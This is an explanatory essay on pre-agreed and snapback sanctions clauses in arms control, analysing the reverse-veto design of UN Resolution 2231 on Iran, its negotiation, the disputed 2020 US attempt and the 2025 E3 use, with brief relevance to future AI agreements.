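# Pre-agreed and snapback sanctions clauses in arms control and in AI agreements

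## Why agreements fix penalties in advance

A pre-agreed sanctions clause settles the penalty for breaking an agreement before anyone has broken it. Without one, the other parties must decide after a breach whether to punish it, how severely, and at whose expense. This is usually a bad time to decide, because trade with the violator has resumed, governments have changed, and allies who agreed on the terms may disagree about whether the other side has broken them. The best-known remedy is snapback, which restores lifted sanctions by a procedure fixed in advance, without a new decision to impose them. Diplomats wrote it into the arrangements for the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Three European states used it in 2025, and Russia and China still deny that their action had any effect. Anyone drafting an international agreement on AI will face the same difficulty, because a limit on building AI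 systems does little if breaking it carries no penalty.

Between 2006 and 2010 the UN Security Council passed a series of resolutions against Iran, after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, reported it for breaking its inspection obligations. In July 2015 Iran concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with Germany, the European Union and the P5, the Council's five permanent members: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and in return the Security Council lifted its sanctions. The United States withdrew in May 2018. Iran was complying at the time, according to Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association in Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back* (2025). Iran began breaching the limits in 2019. Israel and the United States bombed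 its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors, and on 28 August France, Germany and the United Kingdom (together the E3) started the snapback procedure.

### After detection

Before most arms control treaties existed, the American strategist Fred Iklé argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that detection alone does not deter a government from cheating. The government must also fear that the consequences will outweigh its gains. Iklé developed the point in a magazine article a year later, which Roberts (2001) reassessed in *Revisiting Fred Iklé’s 1961 Question, “After Detection—What?”*.

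Iklé's account of why violations go unpunished has aged well. He expected the injured country to let the matter drop so as not to endanger "long-term policies which seem more promising" than answering a violation that had already succeeded. He put little faith in world opinion because people soon forget violations. He also distinguished military responses that merely restore the position before the agreement from those that leave the cheater worse off than if it had never signed. The first kind deters poorly, because a government that expects, at worst, to end up where it started has little to lose by cheating, or in Iklé's phrase, "heads you lose, tails we're even". Snapback seems close to this weaker kind, because it returns a state to sanctions it has already lived under.

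By 2001 the United States had joined more than thirty arms control measures, some with their own inspectorates, but Roberts found few cases in which anyone had restored compliance, except after a change of regime. Part of his explanation is that the victim of cheating is obvious in a treaty between two rivals, while most members of a treaty with more than a hundred states face no threat from any particular cheat. He saw this in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose Middle Eastern members showed little interest in North Korea's violations and whose East Asian members showed little in Iraq's. India and Pakistan were outside the NPT, so they did not break it when they tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council agreed on the restraint they wanted to see, but the United States then found almost no support for economic penalties.

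Some evidence points the other way. Roberts reports that Robert Gallucci, who negotiated the 1994 nuclear agreement with North Korea for the United States, thought sanctions helped persuade Pyongyang to agree. Gallucci was assessing his own success, so he may be biased. Beijing had also made clear that it would not accept new sanctions, so if he is right, much of the effect probably came from the threat of sanctions.

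Roberts also suspected that governments found it more convenient to dispute Washington's evidence than to commit to punishment, and some probably did. But two years after he wrote, the United States invaded Iraq over banned weapons, and its own inspectors then found no stockpiles of them. A clause that removes the hesitation before punishment also removes the time in which such mistakes can come to light.

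### How the Security Council imposes sanctions

Binding worldwide sanctions come from the UN Security Council, which imposes them under *Chapter VII* of the UN Charter, the part of the UN's founding treaty that deals with threats to the peace. Under Article 39 the Council determines that a threat exists. Under Article 41 it may then order measures short of armed force, such as cutting trade, transport links or diplomatic relations. All UN members have agreed, in Article 25, to carry out the Council's decisions.

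That article is in the United Nations' *Chapter V*, as is the voting rule. The Council's fifteen members are the P5 and ten others whom the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. Non-procedural decisions need nine votes in favour, including "the concurring votes of the permanent members". Read literally, this means that all five must vote yes. In practice, only a vote against counts as a veto, so a permanent member can abstain without blocking a decision, according to the United Nations' *Voting System*. Resolution 2504 passed in 2020 with one permanent member in favour and the other four abstaining, which *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, a note on Council procedure, describes as rare.

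The UN Charter requires parties to a dispute to abstain mainly from Security Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI. They may vote on sanctions under Chapter VII, so a permanent member can veto a penalty against itself, an ally or a customer. The United States and China both have this veto, and any serious AI agreement would need both to sign.

On 9 September 2026, the IAEA's board voted to refer Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, according to *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (Massoud, 2026). Eight days later, the Council voted on an American draft to extend for a year the mandate of a panel of experts to monitor sanctions on Iran. Eleven members voted in favour, two more than the minimum, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained, but Russia and China vetoed the draft (*Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep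 monitoring*, Gulf News, 2026).

The threat of a veto often stops a draft resolution before it reaches a vote, according to *Vetoes and the UN Charter* (2022), a legal article about resolutions on atrocities. The same can happen to resolutions on other subjects, so counts of vetoes understate what the veto prevents. The number of new sanctions regimes gives a better idea. International Crisis Group's *Political Divides Drive a Reassessment of UN Sanctions* counts two during the whole Cold War, eleven in the 1990s, and only four in the most recent decade it covers, and cites growing rivalry among the P5 as a cause of the decline.

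The veto makes it hard to change whatever is already in place, so under the ordinary rules, sanctions on Iran would have been hard to restore once the Security Council lifted them. While the old sanctions stood, the United States could preserve them alone by vetoing any resolution to lift them. Once they were lifted, Russia or China could veto any resolution to bring them back. Galbraith (2015), in *Ending Security Council Resolutions*, explains that the governments most concerned about Iranian cheating could not be sure of finding the votes for new sanctions later, so they insisted on a way to reinstate the old ones that any single participant could start.

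A penalty fixed in advance helps during negotiations, well before anyone's compliance is in doubt. Galbraith compares it to the exit clause in a treaty. A government with doubts about a deal will accept it more readily if it can leave later. The right to leave also gives that government more influence in every later dispute over how the others are carrying out their side, an advantage that the other parties are less likely to welcome.

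### The five parts of a penalty clause

Galbraith divides clauses of this sort into an activator, a standard and a length of time. Her subject is how Council resolutions end. For penalties it helps to separate five parts:

1. The trigger is the act or finding that starts the procedure.
2. The decider is whoever has the power to say that the trigger has occurred.
3. The penalty is what then follows.
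4. The clock is the time between trigger and penalty.
5. The expiry is the date on which the arrangement lapses.

The state or body entitled to start the procedure is the trigger-holder, which may or may not be the decider as well.

A small case from the Yugoslav wars shows all five. In September 1994 the Council, in Resolution 943, suspended some of its sanctions on Serbia and Montenegro, whose government had promised to close its border with the Bosnian Serbs. Galbraith describes the mechanism in a footnote. The trigger was an adverse finding, the decider was the UN secretary-general, the penalty was the return of the suspended sanctions, and the clock was five days. The expiry was 100 days, the length of the suspension the Council had granted.

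In that case, the relief was set to expire, so sanctions would return unless the Council acted. With Iran, by contrast, the right to restore sanctions would have expired permanently if nobody had acted by October 2025. Both are sunset clauses, provisions that end an obligation or an enforcement right on a set date. For a negotiator, who gains by waiting matters more than how long the period lasts.

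Drafters can write four of the five parts precisely and still leave the political dispute unresolved in the fifth. If the trigger is vague, every case becomes an argument about wording. If the decider is a body that votes, the outcome depends on its voting rule. States that want strong enforcement often object to giving someone else the decision. The United States, for example, wanted violators of the Chemical Weapons Convention punished. But *Compliance Mechanisms for Disarmament Treaties* reports that during the negotiations the United States insisted that members of the treaty's governing body should not vote on whether a party was complying, and afterwards maintained that each state must make that judgement for itself.

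### Five designs

States have combined these parts in five main ways.

| Design | Example | What must still happen after a breach |
|---|---|---|
| A treaty lists the penalty, and the members vote on it | Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may suspend a violator's rights | The members must agree to do so |
| A body declares that it intends to act | In 2017 the Security Council stated that it would cut North Korea's oil supply further after another long-range missile launch | The Council must pass a new resolution, which any of the P5 can veto |
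| Old authority revives on breach, or so a state claims | In 2003 Britain and the United States argued that Iraq's breaches had revived a 1990 authorisation to use force | A state must assert the claim and act on it, whatever the others think |
| Sanctions return unless a vote stops them | Under Resolution 2231, UN sanctions on Iran return 30 days after a formal complaint | The Council must vote to keep the sanctions lifted |
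| National law obliges or fast-tracks sanctions | A 2015 US law gave Congress a quick procedure for restoring American sanctions on Iran | One country's government or legislature must act, for its own jurisdiction |

The designs differ mainly in automaticity, the degree to which a penalty follows from a breach without a further political decision. A penalty that needs a vote to take effect is not very automatic, however sternly the treaty describes it. Resolution 2231 makes its penalty highly automatic through a reverse veto, in which the Security Council votes on whether to keep sanctions lifted, so a veto restores them.

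Small differences in wording separate a threat from a commitment. *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (United Nations, 2015) gives the full text of the resolution, which contains both. In paragraph 10 the Council "expresses its intention" to address complaints about non-performance. This wording binds nobody. In paragraphs 11 and 12 the Council "decides" that it will hold a vote within 30 days and that the old sanctions will apply again if the vote fails. Article 25 of the UN Charter obliges every member to carry out the Council's decisions. But when the Council decides only that it will take further action later, as it did with North Korea, a veto can still block that action.

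### Credible or brittle

All five designs raise the question of whether committing to penalties in advance makes enforcement more credible or more brittle. Enforcement is credible if a government tempted to cheat expects to be penalized. It is brittle if the arrangement breaks down when someone invokes the penalty, because states refuse to apply it, dispute that it was due, or abandon the agreement.

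One argument for automatic penalties is that each of Iklé's reasons for expecting no punishment concerns a choice made after the breach. If an agreement removes that choice, or makes the penalty take effect unless someone acts to stop it, a cheater can no longer count on short memories and divided allies.

One objection to fixing penalties in advance is that governments have tried it before. The Covenant of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, required members to sever trade and financial relations immediately with any member that went to war in breach of its promises. Members soon weakened this duty and applied it only once, half-heartedly, against Italy after it invaded Ethiopia in 1935. The penalty was automatic on paper and no member could veto it, but it still depended on dozens of governments being willing to bear the cost. The UN Charter instead gave the decision to the Security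 Council, where the five permanent members hold the veto that snapback was designed to get around.

Davenport saw the same weakness in the Iranian clause a few weeks before the sanctions were due to return. Nobody could block the procedure, but the Council has little power to make states comply, and she warned of a real risk that Russia and China would not enforce the restored measures. The text of Resolution 2231 also records a second weakness. Iran said from the start that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop performing its own commitments under the JCPOA, so punishing a breach would probably end the agreement.

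The E3 and the United States hold that the sanctions have been back in force since September 2025, while Russia and China hold that they remain terminated because the E3 had no right to start the procedure. The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 the American ambassador to the UN, Mike Waltz, told the General Assembly that Washington would work towards an independent multilateral panel to monitor compliance. The clause had restored the sanctions without a vote, at least according to the governments that used it, but appointing monitors required the Council's agreement, and Russia and China refused.

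## How Resolution 2231 restores UN sanctions on Iran

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* ended the Council's sanctions on Iran instead of suspending them, and set the terms for their return. Under paragraph 7(a), seven earlier resolutions lapsed once the IAEA reported that Iran had taken the agreed first steps, which it did in January 2016. Six of them, dating from 2006 to 2010, contained the sanctions and the Council's demands about Iran's nuclear programme. The seventh, Resolution 2224 of 2015, renewed the mandate of the Panel of Experts, the independent investigators who reported on violations.

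Paragraph 12 restores the measures in six earlier resolutions but omits Resolution 2224, so the sanctions could return without a panel to investigate breaches. Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, points out that the Council created the panel in Resolution 1929 and renewed it several times, and that Russia and China can block any attempt to revive it. They did so by vetoing the American draft of September 2026.

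### From notification to midnight

The procedure starts when a "JCPOA participant State" notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" of the deal. Paragraph 10 lists the participants as the P5, Germany, the European Union and Iran. The EU is not a state, so seven governments became trigger-holders. (The United States still claimed to be one of them in 2020, after leaving the deal.)

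Iran's place on the list is odd, because the penalty falls on Iran whoever is at fault. If Iran complained to the Council that France was breaking its promises, and no resolution passed, UN sanctions on Iran would return. RUSI's *Explaining UN 'Snapback' in the Iran Deal*, which the British defence think tank published days before the Council voted, predicted that Iran would sooner leave the deal than complain to the Council.

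After a notification, the Council has 30 days.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The Council receives the notification |
| 1 to 10 | Any Council member may submit a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted |
| After 10 | If nobody has submitted one, the Council's president must do so |
| By 30 | The Council must vote on the draft |
| Any time before the end of day 30 | The notifying state may tell the Council that it considers the issue resolved, which stops the procedure |
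| Midnight GMT after day 30 | If the Council has adopted no such draft, the six old resolutions apply again |

The E3 gave their notification on 28 August 2025. The thirtieth day after that was 27 September, so on their reading the sanctions came back at 00:00 on 28 September.

A Council president who disliked the procedure might delay the vote on the draft resolution, but this would not preserve Iran's sanctions relief. Under paragraph 12, UN sanctions return unless the Council adopts a resolution to continue the relief within 30 days of the notification. A veto, a shortage of votes and a failure to hold a vote therefore all have the same effect. Governments that want sanctions back need only vote no after the notification, while those that want to keep them lifted must assemble a majority that no permanent member opposes.

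Under paragraph 13, only the notifying state can call the procedure off, which turns the 30 days into a bargaining period. The drafters seem to have pictured a single notifying state, since they included no rule for three states that notify together and then disagree about whether Iran has done enough.

### The arithmetic of the reverse veto

The Security Council needs nine votes in favour and no veto to adopt a binding decision, and the same rule governs snapback. An ordinary sanctions draft therefore fails if one permanent member votes against it or if any seven of the fifteen members withhold their votes. Paragraph 11 of Resolution 2231 applies this rule to a draft that would keep sanctions on Iran lifted, so a single veto or seven withheld votes would bring the sanctions back.

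| | Ordinary sanctions resolution | Snapback |
|---|---|---|
| What the Council votes on | Imposing sanctions | Keeping sanctions lifted |
| What happens if the draft fails | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| Smallest group that can prevent sanctions | One permanent member, or any seven members that withhold their votes | Nine members, with none of the P5 against |
| Smallest group that can bring sanctions about | Nine members, with none of the P5 against | After a notification, one permanent member, or any seven members that withhold their votes |

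Under the ordinary rule, Russia could protect Iran by vetoing a sanctions draft that all fourteen other Security Council members support. Under paragraph 11, a British veto would restore the sanctions even if Russia and the thirteen other members voted to keep them lifted.

The states that can trigger snapback therefore have unequal power. Each of the P5 can restore the sanctions alone, by notifying the Council and then vetoing the draft resolution that would preserve Iran's sanctions relief. Germany can also notify the Council, but it has no veto, so it needs a permanent member to vote against the draft or seven members not to vote for it. In theory, seven elected members could restore the sanctions by abstaining, even if all five permanent members wanted the relief to continue.

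Paragraph 12 allows one more way to stop the sanctions, because they return "unless the Security Council decides otherwise". That decision would be an ordinary resolution, which the state that wants the sanctions can also veto.

Paragraph 16 of the resolution used the same device for a different purpose. Sales of certain nuclear-related goods to Iran needed a recommendation from the Joint Commission, the committee of JCPOA participants. A recommendation took effect unless the Council adopted a resolution rejecting it within five working days, so one veto could protect a sale that the commission had endorsed.

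### The JCPOA's own dispute steps

The JCPOA has its own, slower procedure for complaints in paragraphs 36 and 37. The Council annexed the whole deal to Resolution 2231, so both procedures are in one document.

| Step | Who acts | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission | Eight members: one each for the P5, Germany, Iran and the EU | 15 days, longer only by consensus |
| Foreign ministers, if a participant asks for them | The participants' ministers | 15 days, longer only by consensus |
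| Advisory Board, alongside the ministers or instead of them | Three people: one from each side of the dispute and one independent | 15 days to give a non-binding opinion |
| Joint Commission again | The same eight members, who consider the board's opinion | At most 5 days |
| Complainant's choice | If it deems the issue significant non-performance, the complainant may stop performing its own commitments, in whole or in part, or notify the Council, or both | None |

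A complainant that goes through every step spends 35 days before it can notify the Council, and sanctions return 65 days after its first complaint. The accused state cannot extend this process alone, because any extension needs consensus, including the complainant's agreement. For Iranian complaints about sanctions relief, RUSI describes a preliminary round in which a working group under the EU's foreign policy chief gets 30 days, though RUSI thought Iran might try to go straight to the Joint Commission.

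The JCPOA and the resolution describe the notification differently. Under paragraph 37 of the JCPOA, it includes "a description of the good-faith efforts" the complainant made to exhaust the dispute steps. Paragraph 11 of the resolution contains no such requirement, and in paragraph 10 the Council merely "encourages" participants to use the JCPOA's procedures. However, the Council endorsed the JCPOA, and in paragraph 11 it said it would consider "any opinion" from the Advisory Board, which exists only within those dispute steps.

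Paragraph 11 can be read on its own, so that a participant may notify the Council on the first day of a dispute. Craft (2020), then the American ambassador to the UN, defended a plain reading of this kind in *Letter dated 21 August 2020*, though she was arguing about who could start snapback. She objected to supplanting the resolution's "plain text with silent conditions". Paragraph 11 can also be read together with the annex, so that a notification counts only after the dispute steps. Iran, Russia and China took that view against the E3 in 2025, as Sedehi explains.

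The plain reading fits the operative words better, since the Council "decides" in paragraph 11 and only "encourages" in paragraph 10. But it leaves paragraph 37 with very little effect, which is awkward for anyone who thinks the participants intended that paragraph to matter.

RUSI found another gap while the resolution was still a draft. Under the JCPOA, only the original complainant can take a dispute to the Council. If Iran complained, was not satisfied with the outcome and stopped carrying out its commitments, the other participants might have no complaint to refer. Iran's exit might also arguably have ended the deal, and the snapback clause with it. RUSI suggested that the other side file a parallel complaint whenever Iran filed one, and that the resolution confirm that snapback would survive an Iranian exit. The Council adopted the resolution without that confirmation. Paragraph 11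 closes most of the gap if it is read on its own, because it lets any participant state notify the Council, regardless of who complained first.

### What the drafters left open

Neither the resolution nor the JCPOA defines significant non-performance. The JCPOA limited Iran to enriching uranium to 3.67 percent for 15 years and to running 5,060 centrifuges of its oldest type at its main enrichment plant for 10, but the drafters did not tie the snapback trigger to these or any other numerical limits. Under paragraph 11, it is enough that a participant "believes" the breach is significant, so either a stockpile slightly over its limit or a secret weapons programme could start the snapback process.

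The IAEA, which has the inspectors, has no role in triggering snapback. Paragraph 4 asks its director general to tell the Council whenever there are reasonable grounds to believe that an issue directly affects Iran's commitments, but such a report does not start the process. Governments decide whether to act on a report, and they can act without one.

Resolution 2231 doesn't give anyone the job of checking that a notification is valid, and it has no procedure for testing whether the sender is still a participant or has followed the right steps. If no member submits a draft resolution, the Security Council president "shall submit" one. Each government therefore decides for itself whether a notification has started the countdown, and so whether the sanctions are in force when it ends.

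Under paragraph 12, snapback restores "all of the provisions" of the six resolutions. In her interview with Just Security, Davenport lists among them an arms embargo, bans on ballistic missile activity and a binding demand that Iran suspend all uranium enrichment. A few exemptions remain, including one for rebuilding the Arak reactor to produce less plutonium, and paragraph 14 gives existing contracts some protection. Otherwise, a participant that objects to a minor breach must choose between restoring all the sanctions and restoring none, whereas under the JCPOA it could withhold part of its own performance. New Zealand's foreign minister, Murray McCully, who chaired the Council on the day of the vote, warned against letting "small missteps and misunderstandings" derail the deal, according to the United Nations summary of the meeting.

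There is a good reason the clause has no lighter penalties for lighter breaches. If the Council had to choose the penalty after each breach, any permanent member could veto all but the mildest. The drafters could instead have fixed a penalty for each kind of breach in advance, but that would have required the definitions they avoided.

### How the negotiators arrived at it

In May 2015, two months before the deal, the American and Russian positions looked irreconcilable. *US Aims to Make Iran Nuclear Deal Immune to Russian, Chinese Veto* (The Moscow Times, 2015) quotes Samantha Power, the American ambassador to the UN, who wanted sanctions to return in a way "that doesn't require Russian and Chinese support or a vote for snapback". Her Russian counterpart, Vitaly Churkin, ruled out any automatic penalty, saying "There can be no automaticity, none whatsoever" (Sherman, *Russia Rejects Immediate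 Sanctions ‘Snap-Back’ Should Iran Break Nuclear Deal*). According to a 2015 policy brief from FDD, a Washington think tank hostile to the deal, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, objected in principle to unilateral snapback for Iran "or any other country".

The compromise came within weeks. On 28 May, Associated Press' *Officials say Russia, US bridging differences over Iran 'snap-back' sanctions* (2015) reported, citing two unnamed officials, that Moscow and Washington were close to a formula. Gérard Araud, the French ambassador in Washington, had already publicly described what he called a French idea, in which sanctions would return automatically and Russia or China would have to propose a vote to stop them. The Christian Science Monitor's *Six world powers agree on Iran 'snapback'*, a Reuters story, later reported, citing Western officials, that all six powers had tentatively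 agreed on a mechanism but Iran had not yet accepted it. Russian and Chinese officials did not confirm this at the time.

Unlike Araud's version, the final text requires the president to table a draft if no member does, so nobody has to ask for the vote. This difference probably mattered to Moscow. Churkin could say that the Council still decided, and Power could say that no Russian or Chinese vote would stop the sanctions. Later that summer, in the Atlantic Council's *Snapback*, Araud called the result an "inversed veto procedure" that required "unprecedented flexibility" from the P5.

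All fifteen members voted for the resolution on 20 July 2015, but then described it quite differently. According to the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *7488th meeting* (2015), US ambassador Samantha Power said that any participant who believed Iran was violating the deal could start a process that "will reinstate" the sanctions. The French ambassador spoke of reinstating them automatically. Russian ambassador Vitaly Churkin praised "a reliable filter", meaning that every dispute would go to the Joint Commission for collective consideration, and said that Russia had taken special care over the Council's prerogatives. China's ambassador did not mention the return of sanctions.

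Churkin's speech is good evidence that Russia treated the JCPOA's dispute steps as part of the deal ten years before that argument became useful to it. The speech carries less legal weight, because one member's remarks after a vote cannot add a condition to a text that fifteen members adopted.

Paragraph 27 addresses Lavrov's worry about "any other country", although none of the negotiators says in their accounts who asked for it. In it the Council decided that the JCPOA's provisions apply only between Iran and the other participants and should not set precedents for any other state or for principles of international law. Under paragraph 24, this disclaimer remains in force even after the sanctions return. It does not prevent drafters from copying the design into another agreement, but they could not claim that Russia and China had accepted reverse vetoes in general.

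Iran's role in designing the clause became a public dispute in October 2025, soon after the E3 used it. Lavrov called the clause a "legal trap" and "to a large extent Zarif's own creation", according to *Zarif and Lavrov*, an article by the Iranian-American advocacy group NIAC. Lavrov said that Mohammad Javad Zarif, Iran's foreign minister during the talks, had settled the clause directly with John Kerry, then the American secretary of state. The other participants "merely observed" the final stage, Lavrov told reporters, according to the Russian state news agency TASS.

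Zarif replied, "Lavrov is lying," Iran International reported. He said Russia and France had put forward a very bad plan for the old resolutions and Iran had worked hard to replace it. According to The New Region, he also said Kerry had proposed suspending the resolutions for six months at a time. Iran's relief would then have come up for renewal twice a year. The Council granted Serbia and Montenegro a similar but shorter suspension, of 100 days, in 1994.

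Both men had decisions to defend. Iranian hardliners had long blamed Zarif for accepting snapback, and Lavrov was explaining how Russia came to vote for a mechanism it now called void. The reports from 2015 are a better guide. They fit badly with Lavrov's account of Russia as an onlooker, since they show it bargaining over the formula in May. They support Zarif's claim that the idea was French, but none of them names Russia as its co-author.

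Lavrov also said that the Iranians accepted the clause because they never expected the United States to withdraw, according to China Daily (2025). This is only partly convincing, because Reuters reported in May 2015 that Moscow, Beijing and Tehran all wanted assurances that Washington could not force snapback alone, and that they thought the risk would grow if a Republican won the presidency in 2016. They did not get those assurances, since the final text let the United States both start snapback and veto any resolution that would stop it. Tehran seems to have worried more about a hostile president using the clause from inside the deal than about one who would leave first and try to use it afterwards.

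## The United States attempt of 2020

In August 2020, more than two years after leaving the JCPOA, the United States tried to use the snapback clause. By then nobody on the Security Council seriously disputed that Iran was breaking the deal. Iran held nearly twelve times the permitted amount of uranium by November 2020, according to *United States Fails to Secure Multilateral Snapback Sanctions Against Iran* (2021), a note in an American law journal. The other members objected to the United States bringing the complaint, because paragraph 11 allows a "JCPOA participant State" to trigger snapback and they thought the United States had stopped being one.

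### The arms embargo vote

The United States' immediate concern was the UN embargo on conventional arms to Iran, which Resolution 2231 had kept for five years, until October 2020. In April 2020, American officials began planning to use snapback if they could not extend the embargo by an ordinary resolution.

The United States first tried an ordinary Security Council resolution. Its June draft would have authorised states to inspect ships and seize weapons, and set up a new sanctions committee, according to *Vote on the Iran Arms Embargo Resolution* (2020) by Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council. By August the United States had cut the draft to a single operative decision, to extend the existing restrictions until the Council decided otherwise.

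The members voted by letter because of the pandemic, and on 14 August the president announced two votes in favour, two against and eleven abstentions. Only the Dominican Republic joined the United States in voting for the draft. Russia and China voted against it, but it would have failed anyway because it was seven short of the nine votes in favour it needed.

France, Germany and Britain all abstained despite worrying about the embargo ending in October, and complained of Iranian arms transfers to Yemen, Lebanon, Syria and Iraq, according to the explanations in *Letter dated 15 August 2020 from the President of the Security Council* (Djani, 2020). Britain abstained because the draft clearly could not win the Council's support, and Belgium because it might endanger the JCPOA. Kelly Craft, the American ambassador, replied that the United States had every right to start snapback and would do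 so within days. China's ambassador had already said the United States was ineligible to start it.

### Thirty days without a draft

On 20 August Mike Pompeo, the secretary of state, delivered the notification, which Craft circulated as *Letter dated 20 August 2020 from the Permanent Representative* (2020). He wrote "as one of the JCPOA participants identified in paragraph 10" and listed six Iranian nuclear breaches, including enriching uranium above 3.67 percent and stockpiling more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium. To show that other remedies had failed, he cited the E3's January complaint to the Joint Commission. The United States no longer sat on that commission, and the E3 opposed his notification.

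Pompeo's letter also mentioned Iran's arms transfers, but he called them irrelevant to the finding of non-performance. At his press conference that day, however, he said the restored sanctions "will continue the arms embargo" (transcript, *Secretary Michael R. Pompeo at a Press Availability*, 2020). Because the clause restores either all the sanctions or none, the United States could use a complaint about uranium to pursue its aim of stopping weapons sales.

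Thirteen of the Council's fifteen members, all except the United States and the Dominican Republic, wrote to its president to oppose the move, according to Security Council Report's *September 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020). The E3 called the notification "incapable of having legal effect". Estonia's deputy ambassador argued more cautiously that, since the deal's original participants disagreed about American status, the notification should not count for snapback purposes.

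On 25 August, at a meeting on the Middle East, the Russian ambassador asked that month's president, Indonesia's ambassador Dian Triansyah Djani, how he would proceed. Djani answered that one member had a particular position and a significant number had differing views, so there was no consensus and he was "not in the position to take further action". According to the meeting record (UN Security Council, 2020), Germany's representative then supported "the President's view" that the notification was null and void, though Djani had not expressed that view. Kelsey Davenport told Just Security in 2025 that the president had said the United States could not use the mechanism because it was no longer a participant, but according to the record he only declined to act.

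Nobody tabled the draft resolution that paragraph 11 requires, and the September president, from Niger, also took no action. This inaction was consistent with both sides' positions. Craft had argued that the sanctions would return whether or not anyone tabled a draft, which follows from paragraph 12 if the notification was valid. The other members held that there was nothing to vote on because no valid notification had arrived.

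Submitting a draft resolution to keep sanctions lifted would have done little for Iran's defenders, because the United States could have vetoed it. They would also have come close to admitting that the 30-day period had begun. Under a reverse veto, opponents of sanctions have few other defences once a permanent member is determined to restore them, so they have a strong incentive to deny that the procedure ever started.

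On 19 September Pompeo declared that "virtually all UN sanctions have returned", and the United States threatened to penalise countries that failed to enforce them, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Defies United States on Sanctions Snapback*. Two days later a US executive order placed sanctions on more than two dozen people and organisations linked to Iranian arms programmes. The E3, Russia and China repeated that nothing had changed at the UN.

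António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, avoided taking a side. He wrote to the Council that there appeared to be uncertainty about whether the process had begun, and that it was not for him "to proceed as if no such uncertainty exists". The secretary-general provides staff for the Council's sanctions committees and appoints the experts who monitor compliance, but VOA reported that Guterres would not take either step for Iran "pending clarification".

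Joe Biden had campaigned on rejoining the JCPOA if Iran complied with it. In February 2021, a month after he took office, his administration withdrew the American letters and told the Council that the sanctions remained terminated.

### The American argument

The legal case was stronger than its reception suggests. Craft set it out the day after the notification. Paragraph 10 gives a list that includes the United States and labels it "the 'JCPOA participants'", a standard way to define a term for the rest of a document. Paragraph 11 adds the word "State", which excludes the European Union. Craft argued that this showed the drafters had considered which participants should be able to trigger snapback, knew how to narrow the group, and had excluded only the European Union. They could have limited the right to states "currently" participating, or to those fully performing their commitments,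 she said, but did neither.

She also argued that no government can amend a Security Council resolution by changing its own policy. Her example was a 2020 resolution on Mali, which defined "the Malian parties" as the government and two armed coalitions. If one of the three later fell out with the others, it would remain a Malian party until a new resolution changed the definition, whatever any UN member declared.

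The last step in the American argument separates the resolution from the deal. The United States held that the JCPOA was a political arrangement that was not legally binding. It argued that the Council had endorsed and annexed the deal without making it binding, since "endorses" does not impose a legal obligation as "decides" does. On this view, the United States could stop performing in May 2018 without breaking any legal obligation, and its exit could not affect a right that came from the resolution. Craft used the same point against critics who said that a state in breach cannot claim the benefits of an agreement, arguing that the principle did not apply because the United States had breached nothing binding.

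FDD (2020), the think tank that had opposed the deal in 2015, defended this reading as the most straightforward one, since the resolution does not say how the definition could change. The JCPOA also has no procedure for withdrawal, so neither document identifies when a participant stops being one.

### The reply

"Participant" most naturally means a state that takes part in the deal. A 2020 post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, *Pompeo’s Attempt to “Snapback” UN Security Council Sanctions on Iran*, pointed out that the Council names the states in paragraph 10 only to encourage them to resolve their disputes. The list may only record who was in the deal in July 2015. The Congressional Research Service (2020) found it unclear whether the term covered a government that had stopped carrying out the deal.

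Craft's comparison with Mali is weaker than it looks. The phrase "the Malian parties" works almost like a name, because an armed group from Mali remains Malian whatever it does, whereas "participant" describes a role that a state can give up.

Trump had also ordered the secretary of state to "cease the participation of the United States" in the JCPOA, in a section of his memorandum of 8 May 2018 headed "Ending United States Participation in the JCPOA". Josep Borrell, the EU's foreign policy chief and coordinator of the Joint Commission, said in a statement that Sautter (2020) passed to the Council that the United States had taken part in no JCPOA activity since. A legal memorandum published by Just Security (2020) relied on the same fact. Craft replied that Trump's memorandum concerned only the political deal and did not mention Resolution 2231. That is true, but the resolution gives the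 right to trigger snapback to participants in that deal.

Other members argued from fairness. Niger, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, South Africa and Tunisia wrote jointly that the resolution and the JCPOA were "inextricably linked" and "mutually contingent", so a state that chose to leave one could not invoke the other (UN Security Council, *Letter dated 20 August 2020 from the Permanent Representatives*, 2020). Viet Nam's ambassador linked enjoying rights to fulfilling obligations. The International Court of Justice had relied on a similar principle in 1971, when it advised that South Africa had lost its right to administer Namibia by disowning the obligations that came with that right.

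The reply about lost rights is the most vulnerable of these, because it works best if the JCPOA was legally binding. The United States denied that it was, and the wording of the deal does little to support the idea. The argument about the word "participant" depends only on what the Council meant, and the Council wrote the clause so that parties to a bargain could enforce it. On the American reading, a government could walk out, ignore all its own commitments, and still end the arrangement for those who had stayed. Iran would also keep its right to trigger snapback for ever. The objectors had the better reading, though the text did not make it as plain as the E3 suggested in their letters. In 2025 Russia, China and Iran used the argument about lost rights against the E3.

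### How it was settled without a ruling

Guterres was waiting for a clarification that the Security Council could not give. A resolution confirming that the sanctions were back would have needed nine votes, and a much milder US text had just received two. The United States could have vetoed any resolution denying that they were back. No court considered the question.

UN sanctions depend on officials to staff the committees and on governments to inspect cargo, freeze accounts and refuse export licences. The attempt failed because the Secretariat withheld its support and the governments whose enforcement mattered carried on as before. Formally, the United States could restore the sanctions alone, but it needed other governments to accept that its letter was a notification, and thirteen Council members did not.

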